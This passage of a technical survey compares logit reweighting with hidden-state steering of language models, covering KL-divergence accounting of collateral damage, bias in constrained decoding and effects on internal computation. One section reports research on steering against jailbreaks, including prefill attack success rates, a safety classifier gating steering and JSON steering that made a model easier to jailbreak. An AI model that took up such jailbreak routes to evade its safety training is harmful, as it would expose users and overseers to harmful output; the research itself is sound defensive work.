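with $\lambda$ set so that the average score is exactly $m$. (If the unsteered model already reaches $m$, no change is needed.) *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof for scores that should be low, and the same steps work for scores that should be high. Take any other distribution $r$ and substitute the formula for $q$ into $\mathrm{KL}(r\|q)$. Rearranging gives

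$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[s]-\log Z.$$

If $r$ meets the goal, $\mathbb{E}_r[s]$ is at least $m$, so the last two terms come to at least $\lambda m-\log Z$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q).$$

Any other way of meeting the goal moves further from the unsteered model, by at least its own distance from the tilt.

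Take the context "The talks will" and suppose the unsteered model gives "start" and "begin" 10% each, and "commence" and "resume" 40% each. The control favours the two simple words, which together hold 0.20 of the probability, and adds 1.5 to their logits. Their weight becomes $0.20\times e^{1.5}=0.896$, the other words keep 0.80, and $Z$ is 1.696. The simple words' share rises to $0.896/1.696=0.528$. The two divergences are

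$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=1.5\times 0.528-\log 1.696=0.264$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\log 1.696-1.5\times 0.20=0.228.$$

If the text follows $p$ and every position resembles this one, the second value implies that fixed-text perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{0.228}$, or about 1.26. For a score that only marks tokens as favoured or not, the tilt also gives the smallest possible $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, so no method could raise the probability of the simple words to 0.528 with a smaller increase in perplexity on such text. Reporting the 26% rise as collateral damage would therefore count the target effect as damage.

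### Required and avoidable change

The same example shows how to split the divergence of any control, including one that does not use a uniform bias. Let $a$ be the favoured set's share under the unsteered model and $b$ its share under the controlled one. Inside the set, $q(v)$ is $b$ times the probability of $v$ given that the token is in the set, and $p(v)$ splits in the same way. The log of their ratio is therefore a sum of two parts, and the divergence becomes

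$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\underbrace{b\log\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}}_{\text{required}}+\underbrace{b\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{in}}\|p_{\text{in}})+(1-b)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{out}}\|p_{\text{out}})}_{\text{avoidable}}.$$

The minimum divergence depends only on the set's share of probability before and after the control is applied, so every control that moves that share from 0.20 to 0.528 produces at least 0.264 nats. Any additional divergence comes from changing the relative odds among tokens within the set or among those outside it, which a uniform bias does not do.

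Suppose a control raises the total probability of the simple words to 0.528 but gives "start" 90% of that share and "begin" 10%. The two words were equally likely before, so the divergence within the set is $0.9\log 1.8+0.1\log 0.2=0.368$ nats. Multiplying by the set's share of 0.528 adds 0.194 nats to the total divergence. The last row of the table applies the same 90/10 split to "resume" and "commence" instead.

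| Control | start | begin | commence | resume | $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ | Perplexity on text that follows $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | × 1 |
| bias of 1.5 on both simple words | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.264 | 0.228 | × 1.26 |
| same share, uneven within the set | 0.476 | 0.053 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.459 | 0.331 | × 1.39 |
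| same share, uneven outside the set | 0.264 | 0.264 | 0.047 | 0.424 | 0.438 | 0.637 | × 1.89 |

The two directions rank the last two controls differently. $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is slightly higher for the control that prefers "start" to "begin", although that swap hardly affects the meaning. The control that replaces "commence" with "resume" can introduce an error, since talks can only resume if they have already begun. $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ happens to rank them more sensibly here, but neither direction takes account of meaning. The avoidable part is an upper limit on the damage at that step, because some of that change may be harmless.

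### Why the optimum doesn't settle the matter for logit methods

Logit reweighting seems to have a clear advantage over hidden-state steering because it can produce a wider range of output distributions. It can add the same bias to any set of tokens, and as Camargo showed, a suitable score can produce any distribution over the tokens that the model might write. Adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state just before the unembedding matrix $W$ changes the logits by $\alpha W v$, so steering is also an exponential tilt, but only with scores of the form $Wv$. In GPT-2-XL, the 1,600 numbers in $v$ would have to set the scores of about 50,000 tokens, and for most sets of tokens, no $v$ raises all their scores equally without changing the others.

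The advantage depends on having the right score. Suppose a word list contains "start" but not "begin". Raising the two words' joint share to 0.528 then takes a bias of 2.07 on "start" alone. The split between them becomes 89/11, and the avoidable part is 0.18 nats, almost as much as in the 90/10 example. The tilt is still the smallest change that gives "start" its new probability, but the goal was to raise the joint share of both words.

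Unequal scores also cause avoidable change as the control gets stronger. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses a simplified model with steering just before the unembedding matrix. As strength increases, most tokens associated with the target concept first gain probability and later lose it. Eventually almost all of the probability goes to the few tokens with the highest log-odds of appearing in texts about the concept rather than in the comparison texts. The paper reports the same rise and fall in modern language models. Strong steering therefore keeps adding avoidable change within the favoured set after the set already has most of the probability. The same would happen with logit reweighting if its scores varied from token to token, as they do in DExperts.

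### The best next token and the best text

Even if the tilt at each step is the smallest possible, the change to the distribution over whole texts may not be. Suppose a model writes three random bits, so that each of the eight strings has a probability of 1/8, and a rule allows only 000, 001 and 111. The smallest change that satisfies the rule gives each allowed string a probability of 1/3, for a KL divergence from the original distribution of $-\log(3/8)$, or 0.98 nats. A mask that works bit by bit leaves 0 and 1 at 1/2 each for the first bit, because either can still lead to a valid string. The resulting probabilities are 1/4 for 000, 1/4 for 001 and 1/2 for 111, for a divergence of 1.04 nats. The divergence is larger because the mask doesn't account for how many valid strings can follow each bit.

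This happens in practice when software forces a model to produce valid JSON or database queries. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) explains that the usual masks check only whether the text so far fits the grammar. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model can keep opening braces until it runs out of space, leaving the finished text invalid even though every step was valid.

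An ordinary mask multiplies the probability of every token it allows by 1. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) identify the correct factor as the chance that the unsteered model would go on to complete a valid text after that token. In the three-bit example, this chance is 1/2 after a 0 and 1/4 after a 1, so multiplying by it restores the odds of two to one.

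Nie and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. For Qwen3-8B and small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance between the masked output and the correct distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It reached 0.996 on a task with balanced brackets, but that case is extreme because the unmasked model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string.

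Correcting the error can take a lot of computation. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that a method by Park and colleagues, which learns the missing factor from earlier samples, may need thousands of them before it starts to converge. Nie and colleagues found that looking one token ahead reduced the error on brackets by 14% but could increase it on JSON. Exact calculation removed the error, but only for languages small enough to enumerate. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact calculation is intractable in general, even when the only requirement is that a text end at a given length.

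The proof above also applies to softer goals, with whole texts in place of tokens. If $R(y)$ is a reward for the finished text, the smallest change that reaches a given average reward is $Q^*(y)\propto P(y)\,e^{\lambda R(y)}$. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) uses this principle for goals such as making every text about sport and half of them mention a female character. To sample from $Q^*$ one token at a time, a method has to multiply each candidate token's probability by the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ over everything the unsteered model might write after it.

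If a text can only meet or fail a requirement, that factor is the probability of meeting it, which the classifier in FUDGE estimates. A perfect classifier with no limit on the number of candidates would therefore reach the whole-text optimum through logit reweighting alone. A fixed word table can't, because it has no information about the text that follows.

Mudgal and colleagues train a model to estimate the value of each unfinished text, meaning the average reward if the unsteered model writes the rest. Adding $\lambda$ times this value to the logits gives the best trade-off between expected reward and divergence at the next token, and they prove that this solution is unique. They note that their token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the one for whole texts. Suppose every continuation of "start" has a reward of 0.5, while half the continuations of "begin" have a reward of 1 and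 half have 0. Both words have a value of 0.5, so the method does not change their relative odds. With $\lambda=2$, the whole-text optimum multiplies the odds of "begin" against "start" by 1.54, because it can also make the better continuations of "begin" more likely.

The divergence for a whole text can be small when a method selects among finished responses. In best-of-$K$ sampling, the unsteered model generates $K$ responses and a reward model picks one. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper limit of $\log K-(K-1)/K$ for the divergence, which is 1.84 nats for $K=16$, regardless of response length. The bias on simple words adds 0.264 nats per token and reaches that total after seven tokens, though the two methods have different goals. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that best-of-$K$ approaches the whole-text optimum under simplifying assumptions, including a model without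 memory. It also shows that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and divergence must produce nearly the same distribution as the optimum. The same standard can therefore apply to logit reweighting and hidden-state steering if both aim at the same reward.

### Limiting the divergence from steering

Entesari and colleagues try to bring steering closer to that optimum. They add a separate vector at each position just before the unembedding matrix and adjust the vectors to raise a reward. This kind of steering still can't generally reach $Q^*$, because the vector for position 20, for example, is the same whatever the first 19 tokens were.

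Their method penalises each vector for its effect on the output instead of its length, since vectors of equal length can have very different effects. They show that, for small changes, the divergence at one step is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability under the unsteered model. Raising every logit by the same amount gives zero variance, which is correct because the output distribution doesn't change. The approximation becomes less accurate as the changes grow. For the bias of 1.5 on simple words it gives 0.18 nats, while the true values are 0.264 and 0.228, depending on the direction of the divergence.

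The method found the highest-scoring responses on average in six of seven model-task combinations, across four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Diversity and coherence were similar to those of best-of-$K$. These scores are for the best response found during the search, so they don't show what a typical steered response is like.

Another approach is to choose the steering strength from a limit on the divergence. In July 2025, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram did this in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* to make models write shorter reasoning. Their steering vector was the average difference in hidden states between long and concise solutions to 50 problems. They then derived the largest strength that keeps $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ at or below 0.001 nats, using how fast the logits change along the vector and how much that rate changes as the strength increases.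 Solutions became up to 67% shorter with about the same accuracy.

If the logits changed in exact proportion to the push, the divergence limit would allow their squared changes to sum to at most 0.004. The odds between any two tokens could then shift by at most about 9% at a step, which is hard to reconcile with a 67% cut in length. Small shifts can add up over hundreds of tokens, and later tokens also attend to the steered states of earlier ones, whereas the calibration treats each hidden state separately. The actual divergence may also exceed the limit, because the formula's two quantities are estimated from 50 hidden states and the second uses the 95th percentile instead of the maximum. Measuring the divergence on the steered model's own output would show which explanation is right.

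### Divergence on unrelated prompts

For goals such as politeness or refusal, nobody can list the favoured tokens, so the change can't be split into required and avoidable parts. A large divergence on prompts that the control is meant to affect may only show that it works. Divergence on unrelated prompts is much better evidence of collateral damage, because the control should do nothing there, so the required change is zero and all of the divergence is avoidable.

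*Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method called KL-then-steer. The method adds steering vectors of random strength to Llama-2-chat-7B while it processes ordinary questions, and trains it to match the next-token probabilities of the original model without steering. Some training batches have no steering vector, so that the model also behaves normally without steering. The training changes the model's weights, so the right baseline for collateral damage is the original model.

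After training, steering against harmful requests still works on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), probably because jailbreaks don't look like the ordinary questions. Stickland and colleagues tested this with an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. They measured general quality with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 80 sets of questions.

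| Model | Steering multiplier | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| original | −0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| original | −0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
| after KL-then-steer | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
| after KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 88% | 6.43 |
| after KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At −0.75 both models have the same attack success, so their quality scores can be compared directly. Training recovered about a quarter of the lost quality. At −0.5 the trained model kept nearly all of its quality, but attack success barely fell.

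A classifier that turns steering on only for suspicious prompts leaves the output distribution unchanged on every prompt it judges safe. One such classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged all the MT-Bench questions safe, and the original model with this classifier performed about as well as the specially trained one. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, instead train a replacement for the feed-forward network at the steered layer, explicitly aiming to preserve other behaviours. When they steered Gemma-3-4B on corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), harmful requests from datasets not used in training succeeded 42% of the time with the original layer and 14% with the replacement.

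A small divergence on unrelated prompts doesn't guarantee that answers stay the same. If a model assigns 51% probability to "yes" and 49% to "no", and a control swaps the two values, the divergence is 0.0008 nats. That is within the limit set by Azizi and colleagues, yet a model that always picks its most probable token now gives the opposite answer. A larger divergence may come only from probability moving between synonyms.

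The choice of unrelated prompts also matters. A control for simple language is meant to affect nearly every answer, so it has few unrelated prompts, and the split by favoured words is more informative. Steering towards JSON should not affect refusals, so harmful requests count as unrelated prompts for that control. In *Steering Externalities*, JSON steering changed the first tokens of responses to harmful requests and made the model easier to jailbreak, which a test using only everyday questions would have missed.

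## Does changing only the logits leave the model's internal computation intact?

Two controls can change the next-token probabilities by the same number of nats but have very different effects inside the model. Logit reweighting acts only after the last layer, so it leaves the model's internal computation unchanged on a text fixed in advance. When the model writes its own text, each token changed by reweighting becomes part of the input to the next step and changes later hidden states.

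### On a fixed text

Under teacher forcing, a logit bias doesn't change the model's hidden states or the keys and values in its KV cache, which later positions read through attention. The model computes all of these from the input text, and the bias changes only the output scores. If the text is "She peeled an orange and ate it", the next input after "an" is "orange" even if the bias gives "banana" all the probability. DExperts and PREADD run extra models or an extra prompt to get their scores, but those runs have separate hidden states and don't alter those of the main run.

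Steering changes the model's internal computation even when the sentence stays the same. Adding a vector to the output of layer 16 leaves the computation in the first 16 layers unchanged. In the layers above, it changes the hidden states at the steered position and at every later position, because later positions read the altered keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effects of steering at every step can amplify each other as they spread this way. It proposes editing the cached keys and values just once, after the model has processed the prompt.

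Any measure of internal drift is therefore exactly zero for logit reweighting on a fixed text, as is collateral damage under the hidden-state definition, however much harm the method does. Drift can help compare two steering methods, but not a steering method with a logit method.

### When the model writes its own text

When the model generates its own continuation of "She peeled an" with the word "orange" banned, the ban only sets one logit to minus infinity. But the model then writes "onion" instead, and it computes all later hidden states from a context that contains that word. The story may move to a kitchen as a result. The word "an" was already in the text before the ban had any effect, so "mandarin" doesn't fit naturally as a replacement.

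Logit reweighting changes which text the model reads but not how the model processes it. If a researcher runs text generated with reweighted logits through the original model, every hidden state is the same as it was during generation. If the text was generated with steering, running it again without the steering vector gives different hidden states above the steered layer.

Changing the text can still affect the model's internal computation, because models process their own writing differently from other writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models the same 20 prompts and had each model read the responses of all five. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token distributions, which is lower when the model is more certain of the next token. Every model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. The gap was close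 to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

Part of the explanation is that the model internally records how unlikely the latest token was under its own earlier prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that changing this record changes the entropy of the output. A logit bias acts after the model has formed its prediction, so a token that only the bias made likely will still be recorded as unlikely at the next step. The model should then become less certain, as it does when a researcher writes the start of its answer.

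Sampling temperature is a more direct example because the sampler applies it by dividing all the logits by the same number. When Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, entropy fell steadily along the text at low temperature, rose at high temperature, and stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. The temperature was constant within each run, so these trends must come from the text the model had already written. Asvin G. and Lindsey attribute the fall to unsurprising tokens building up in the text, although repetition, which is common at low temperatures, could also contribute.

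The first words of a response may be especially sensitive to logit changes. According to the same study, a chat model's topic is largely determined before it writes anything, and opening on a different topic raises the entropy of what follows. Banning the word that would have introduced the original topic could therefore disturb more of the answer than banning a word halfway through. Higher entropy makes unlikely tokens more frequent, though it isn't damage in itself. The effect grows with model size, so experiments on models of a few billion parameters could miss some of it.

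### Where the two families meet

Apart from the final normalisation, steering at the end of the model is the same operation as logit reweighting, because adding $\alpha v$ to the hidden state adds $\alpha Wv$ to the logits. No attention layer comes after this point, so the edit never enters the KV cache, and steering here passes the replay test like any other logit bias.

Some logit biases can't be produced by adding a vector to the final hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers and the vocabulary has four words. The logit of "start" is the first number, that of "begin" is the second, that of "commence" is their sum, and that of "resume" is always zero. Adding a vector that raises "start" and "begin" by 1.5 each must also raise "commence" by 3, so no vector can raise "start" and "begin" equally without raising "commence" even more. In GPT-2-XL, the biases $Wv$ that a vector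 $v$ can produce through the unembedding matrix $W$ span at most 1,600 of about 50,000 dimensions.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that, for hidden states that feed directly into a softmax, a method called dual steering changes a target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible. The guarantee covers only this final step from hidden state to softmax output.

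The normalisation matters in practice because it rescales the last hidden state to a standard length. Suppose the steering vector is as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it. Their sum is 1.41 times as long, so rescaling shrinks the hidden state's own contribution to the logits to 71%. The result is a token bias combined with a sampling temperature of 1.41. Unlike a plain logit bias, this combination moves the odds between two tokens with the same bias closer to even.

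Stronger steering further reduces the model's own contribution. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that as the steering strength $\alpha$ grows, the logits of a standard transformer approach values that depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt. This holds for steering at any layer if the vector is added at every position.

### The exponential factor

The same paper derives how the usual steering vector, $v$, changes each token's probability in a simplified model. The model stores one freely chosen vector $h_j$ for each context $c_j$, and its logits are $Wh_j$. The steering vector is the mean of $h_j$ over $q$ contexts that show a concept, $P$, minus the mean over $q$ contexts that don't, $N$. Because $W$ is linear, $Wv$ is the mean of the logits over $P$ minus their mean over $N$.

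The paper then assumes that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Each logit is then the log of a known probability, plus a constant that the softmax cancels. Substituting these logs gives

$$p_\alpha(x\mid c)\propto p(x\mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(x)},\qquad M(x)=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in P}\log p(x\mid c_i)-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\in N}\log p(x\mid c_i).$$

Suppose "laughter" has a probability of 4% in every joyful context and 1% in every comparison context. Then $M$ is $\log 4$, and before renormalising, steering multiplies the weight of "laughter" by 4 at a strength of 1 and by 16 at a strength of 2. $M$ doesn't depend on the current context $c$, so the token gets the same score in every context. In this simplified model, steering amounts to a fixed word table much like the one An and colleagues built by counting words.

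Weak steering raises the average cross-entropy (the log of perplexity) on the training data by about $\alpha^2/2$ times the variance of $M$, the same half-variance rule that Entesari and colleagues use for small changes. The paper concludes that steering always harms overall performance. The proof relies only on the exponential factor, so it also applies to a logit bias with the same scores.

The simplified model has no attention, no feed-forward networks and no normalisation. The paper also assumes that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that each context contains tokens from only one concept. Its claims about which tokens gain probability depend on these two assumptions, but the exponential factor does not.

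In a real transformer, the paper writes the steered logits as

$$z(\alpha)=W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h+\alpha v+R(\alpha)\big),$$

where LN is the normalisation, $h$ is the hidden state at the steered layer, and $R(\alpha)$ collects what the layers above add. The residual stream carries $\alpha v$ to the output unchanged. If $R$ hardly depended on $\alpha$, steering at any layer would be a token bias plus the rescaling described above. The paper's own experiments count against this. When the push was at the final layer, the tokens that dominated under very strong steering generally had the most extreme log-odds. At intermediate layers they generally did not.

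*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar rule for concepts instead of tokens, in which the log-odds that a concept is present change in proportion to steering strength. The rule requires concept directions to be nearly orthogonal, and it can hold at a middle layer. A linear response to steering strength therefore does not prove that steering works as a token bias.

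### Is steering at an earlier layer only a token bias?

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors to make two models better at mathematics. They trained one vector at a time, each for a single layer, without changing the model's weights. Ordinary training of all the weights raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% to 43.8%.

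A steering vector at the last layer raised accuracy to 29.4%, about half of the possible gain, mainly by making the model start its answers with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt without steering raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A change confined to the logits can therefore have a large effect on the reasoning that follows by changing a single word.

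On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured first word was "Step", and the gain was smaller. When the model always took its most probable token, appending "Step" worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector continues to act after the first word, when it is no longer useful. A constant logit bias would have the same drawback.

They also compared how the vectors from different layers change the final hidden state. They averaged the change caused by each layer's vector and computed cosine similarities between these averages, which are 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The changes from all layers except the last had similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, but the change from the last-layer vector had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the rest.

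Steering at earlier layers probably does more than apply the same token bias, even though the similarities are high. A vector at layer 14 reached 40.0% accuracy, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector. If the shared average change were enough to reach 40.0%, training at the last layer could have produced that change directly, but it produced a different and less effective one. Unless that training failed to find a good solution, some of the benefit must come from changes that vary with the context, which averaging removes.

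A vector added just before the final layer improved accuracy more than one added after it, mostly through the layer's feed-forward network. It still promoted "To" at the start, but it also replaced "solution" with "calculations" in one place and promoted Python comments in another. When the same vector bypassed the layer, accuracy fell to around the level of last-layer steering.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides further evidence using function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task, such as turning verbs into the past tense. The study took the hidden state at the end of prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracted the hidden state for prompts without any. Adding the difference to the hidden state for a prompt without examples made the model perform the task. The study covered 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

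A fixed token bias could do some of these tasks. Raising the logits of all capital cities would help a model answer "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, since the model already assigns the right city a higher probability than the others. If the steering vector worked this way, it should point towards city names. Nadaf tested this by passing each vector through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix and listing the 50 tokens with the highest scores. Even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, the lists were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the listed tokens were correct answers to any question in the task.

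This projection skips all the layers in between, and early layers may represent words in a different form from late ones. To allow for that, Nadaf trained a simple correction for each layer, but it raised the average share of correct answers only from 1.8% to 2.3%. The correction can rescale and shift each number in the hidden state but cannot mix them, so a more complicated difference between layers remains possible. The projection does rule out that the vector is a list of answers that $W$ can decode directly.

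The paper's title refers to a separate comparison, which is harder to interpret. Nadaf also passed the unsteered model's hidden states through the unembedding matrix, layer by layer, and checked whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens. For capital cities on the Llama base model, the answer appeared at most 5.6% of the time, although steering at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. Across the 72 pairings of task and model, Nadaf counts 10 such cases in one analysis and 14 in another. A small neural network trained to read the hidden states could recover the answer in five of the 10.

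These readings come from the model without steering, so they don't show how the steered model reached its answer. Nadaf repeated the reading with steering on. On one Mistral model, the share of object colours that appeared in the top ten rose from 1.2% to 91.8%, but on the Llama base model, the share for capitals never exceeded 7.8%. Differences in scoring may explain part of the low Llama figure. A steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the reading covered only the next token.

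### What later layers do with a steered state

A steering vector might change the information the model reasons from, or only push the reasoning towards a particular answer. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task in which these two possibilities have different consequences. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a series of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state is a bit (0 or 1) that depends on the order of the moves.

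They then flipped the model's internal representation of that bit at the token where it appeared, without changing the written token. If the model computes from its hidden state, it should predict the state that results from applying the next move to the flipped bit. It did so 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for the same kind of edit in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, so the edit had given the model a new state to compute from rather than a ready-made answer.

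In one version, the model followed the edited state about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps of its own text. The written text then records one value while the model continues from another, which no logit method could produce. This would be an awkward kind of collateral damage, because a person checking the written steps would find a sudden error with no visible cause.

Ordinary steering doesn't seem to work this way, at least in the two cases Shih and colleagues examined. They took prompts with ten worked examples and shuffled the answers, so the examples no longer demonstrated a task. They then tried to restore correct behaviour by changing the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They tested a Qwen model on converting verbs from present to past tense and a Llama model on translating English into Spanish. For reference, they also copied in the hidden states from the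 unshuffled prompt at the chosen layer and all layers above it, which produced the right answer for all 64 test prompts on each model.

| Change at the last token of the prompt | Qwen, share of the reference effect | Llama, share of the reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| copy the correct prompt's state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| add the function vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
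| add the function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |

The effect is the gain in the log-odds of the right answer over the alternative. Copying the model's own correct state at one layer had almost no effect, while the function vector worked well at its usual strength. At that strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts on Qwen and 26 times as long on Llama. It therefore doesn't recreate the state the model reaches when it understands the task. These ratios may make the push look stranger than it is, though, because the two prompts differ only in how they pair the same words, so the natural difference was bound to be small.

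On Llama, other vectors of equal length had little effect or made things worse. On Qwen, three of them, including a vector for a different task, had effects of 61% to 67%, larger than the intended vector's. Even a random direction had an effect of 17.5%. Adding a vector that long can improve the result for reasons that have little to do with what the vector is supposed to represent.

Two further tests give some support to the idea of a token bias. When Shih and colleagues relabelled the answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old words, which suggests that the vector partly favours particular words. They also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a higher layer. Early subtraction removed the effect, so the layers just above hadn't turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task. This suggests that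 the vector needs to persist through much of the network. The main comparison used only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it can't show how common this is.

Steering at the last layer only pushes the model towards certain tokens. Steering at an earlier layer also includes such a push, but the later layers adapt it to the context. Steering vectors at earlier layers can therefore do more than a fixed bias, but their side effects are also harder to predict.

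Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Steering Works* that hidden states for ordinary inputs lie close to a limited region of the space, and that steering does damage because the later layers become less reliable as it pushes a state away from that region. Their formula closely fits the measured decline in the probability of valid completions, but it has three adjustable parameters for each direction of steering, so it would fit many smooth declines. A strong token bias can also make valid completions less likely, without moving any hidden state on a fixed text. The shape of the decline alone therefore can't establish that displaced hidden states caused it.

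### Intact computation and correct answers

An intact computation doesn't guarantee a correct output, because changing the logits can block the answer the model computed. Suppose a puzzle writer bans every token that contains the letter "g" and asks how many arms an octopus has. The model computes the answer as usual and gives "eight" 95% of the probability. After the ban, the most probable remaining token might be "8", which is correct, or "six", which is wrong. The hidden states at that step are the same as in the unsteered model, so no internal measure can detect the error. It can then affect later text, because a model that has written "six" may go on to describe three pairs of arms.

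Steering can avoid some of these clashes because it acts before the model's next words are determined. For example, a vector that favours mandarins over oranges could also make "a" more likely than "an" before the noun. A logit method can do something similar only if its scores account for likely later words, as FUDGE's do. In the state-tracking experiment, the edited models applied later moves correctly to the changed state, so the continuation can be consistent after an edit. But the changed state was false, so the final answer was wrong for the moves in the prompt.

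Internal preservation and preserved performance are therefore separate properties, and a method can have either one without the other.

### An experiment that separates them

The best available template for such an experiment is Berg and Kaiser's *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026). They had language models describe two imaginary places with meaningless names, six times each. They steered each model towards a positive or negative emotional tone whenever it processed or wrote about one of the places, then switched steering off and asked it to choose a place. More positive steering made the models more likely to choose the steered place, but this could simply be because they had described it more cheerfully.

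To separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden states, Berg and Kaiser ran the same text through the model again without steering and compared the choices. Any preference that remained had to come from the words, and any difference between the two runs had to come from the stored keys and values. They also did the reverse, having the model write all the descriptions without steering and then steering it only while it read them. Both the words and the hidden states influenced the choice. The hidden-state effect was robust in five of the seven models, and random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

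*VERS* (2026) applied a similar test to steered reasoning and got a different result. Its method steers only at paragraph breaks. The test ran 789 finished answers (1.93 million tokens) through the model twice, once with steering at the same places and once without. For the roughly 1% of tokens that come right after a steered break, steering changed the token's probability by a median factor of 793. The edited states in the cache had very little effect on the other 99%, so nearly all the lasting influence must have come through the text, as it does with logit reweighting.

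The difference may be due to how much text the researchers steered, since Berg and Kaiser steered every token about one of the two places. They also measured a choice that depended directly on the steered passages. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that brief steering at the start can shape behaviour long after it ends, but leaves open whether the effect persists through altered hidden states or through the generated words. Running the same text again without steering would help to distinguish between these explanations.

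The same design can measure collateral damage if questions with known answers replace the choice between places. The model first writes a passage of working, and a later question depends on it. Researchers then ask the question, with the control off, in four conditions.

| Working in the context | Model processes it with the control off | Model processes it with the control on |
|---|---|---|
| written with the control off | baseline accuracy | shows damage through hidden states alone |
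| written with the control on | shows damage through the text alone | shows both together |

For logit reweighting, the two columns are identical by construction, so all the damage it does in this table comes through the text. For steering, the difference between the columns shows whether the internal changes affect accuracy. If accuracy is the same in both, the hidden states may still have changed a lot without harming this task.

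A fifth condition keeps the control on while the model answers, as in normal use. For logit reweighting, researchers can save the logits at the answer before and after the bias is added. If the right answer ranks first before the bias but not after, the computation was intact and the bias caused the error. If the right answer ranked first at baseline but a wrong one ranks first even before the bias, the altered text caused the error. For steering, researchers can make a similar check by rerunning the same text with the vector turned off only at the answer.

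Both methods should reach the same target effect before anyone compares their accuracy. The steering runs should also include random vectors of the same length, since Shih and colleagues found on Qwen that adding a large vector can have effects unrelated to its intended direction. The working has to contain information that the final question requires and the prompt doesn't supply. Otherwise the model could answer from the prompt alone, and all four conditions would give similar accuracy even if the control had ruined the working.

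## When does control make text repetitive or less varied?

Controlled text can lose variety within one answer or across many. Suppose a café owner asks a model twenty times to suggest a name for the café. If it answers "The Daily Grind" every time, the owner gets only one name, but a measure of repetition within each answer would miss the problem because no single answer repeats itself. The model could also write twenty different answers that each keep repeating a phrase of their own, which a measure of similarity between answers would miss.

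### Measuring repetition and variety

The sentence "soup is good and soup is good and soup is good" has 11 words, but only four different ones, so its type-token ratio is 4/11, or 0.36. Distinct-n applies the same ratio to runs of n words, called n-grams. The sentence has ten word pairs, four of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.40. "Soup is good on cold days because it warms your hands" also has 11 words and scores 1 on both measures.

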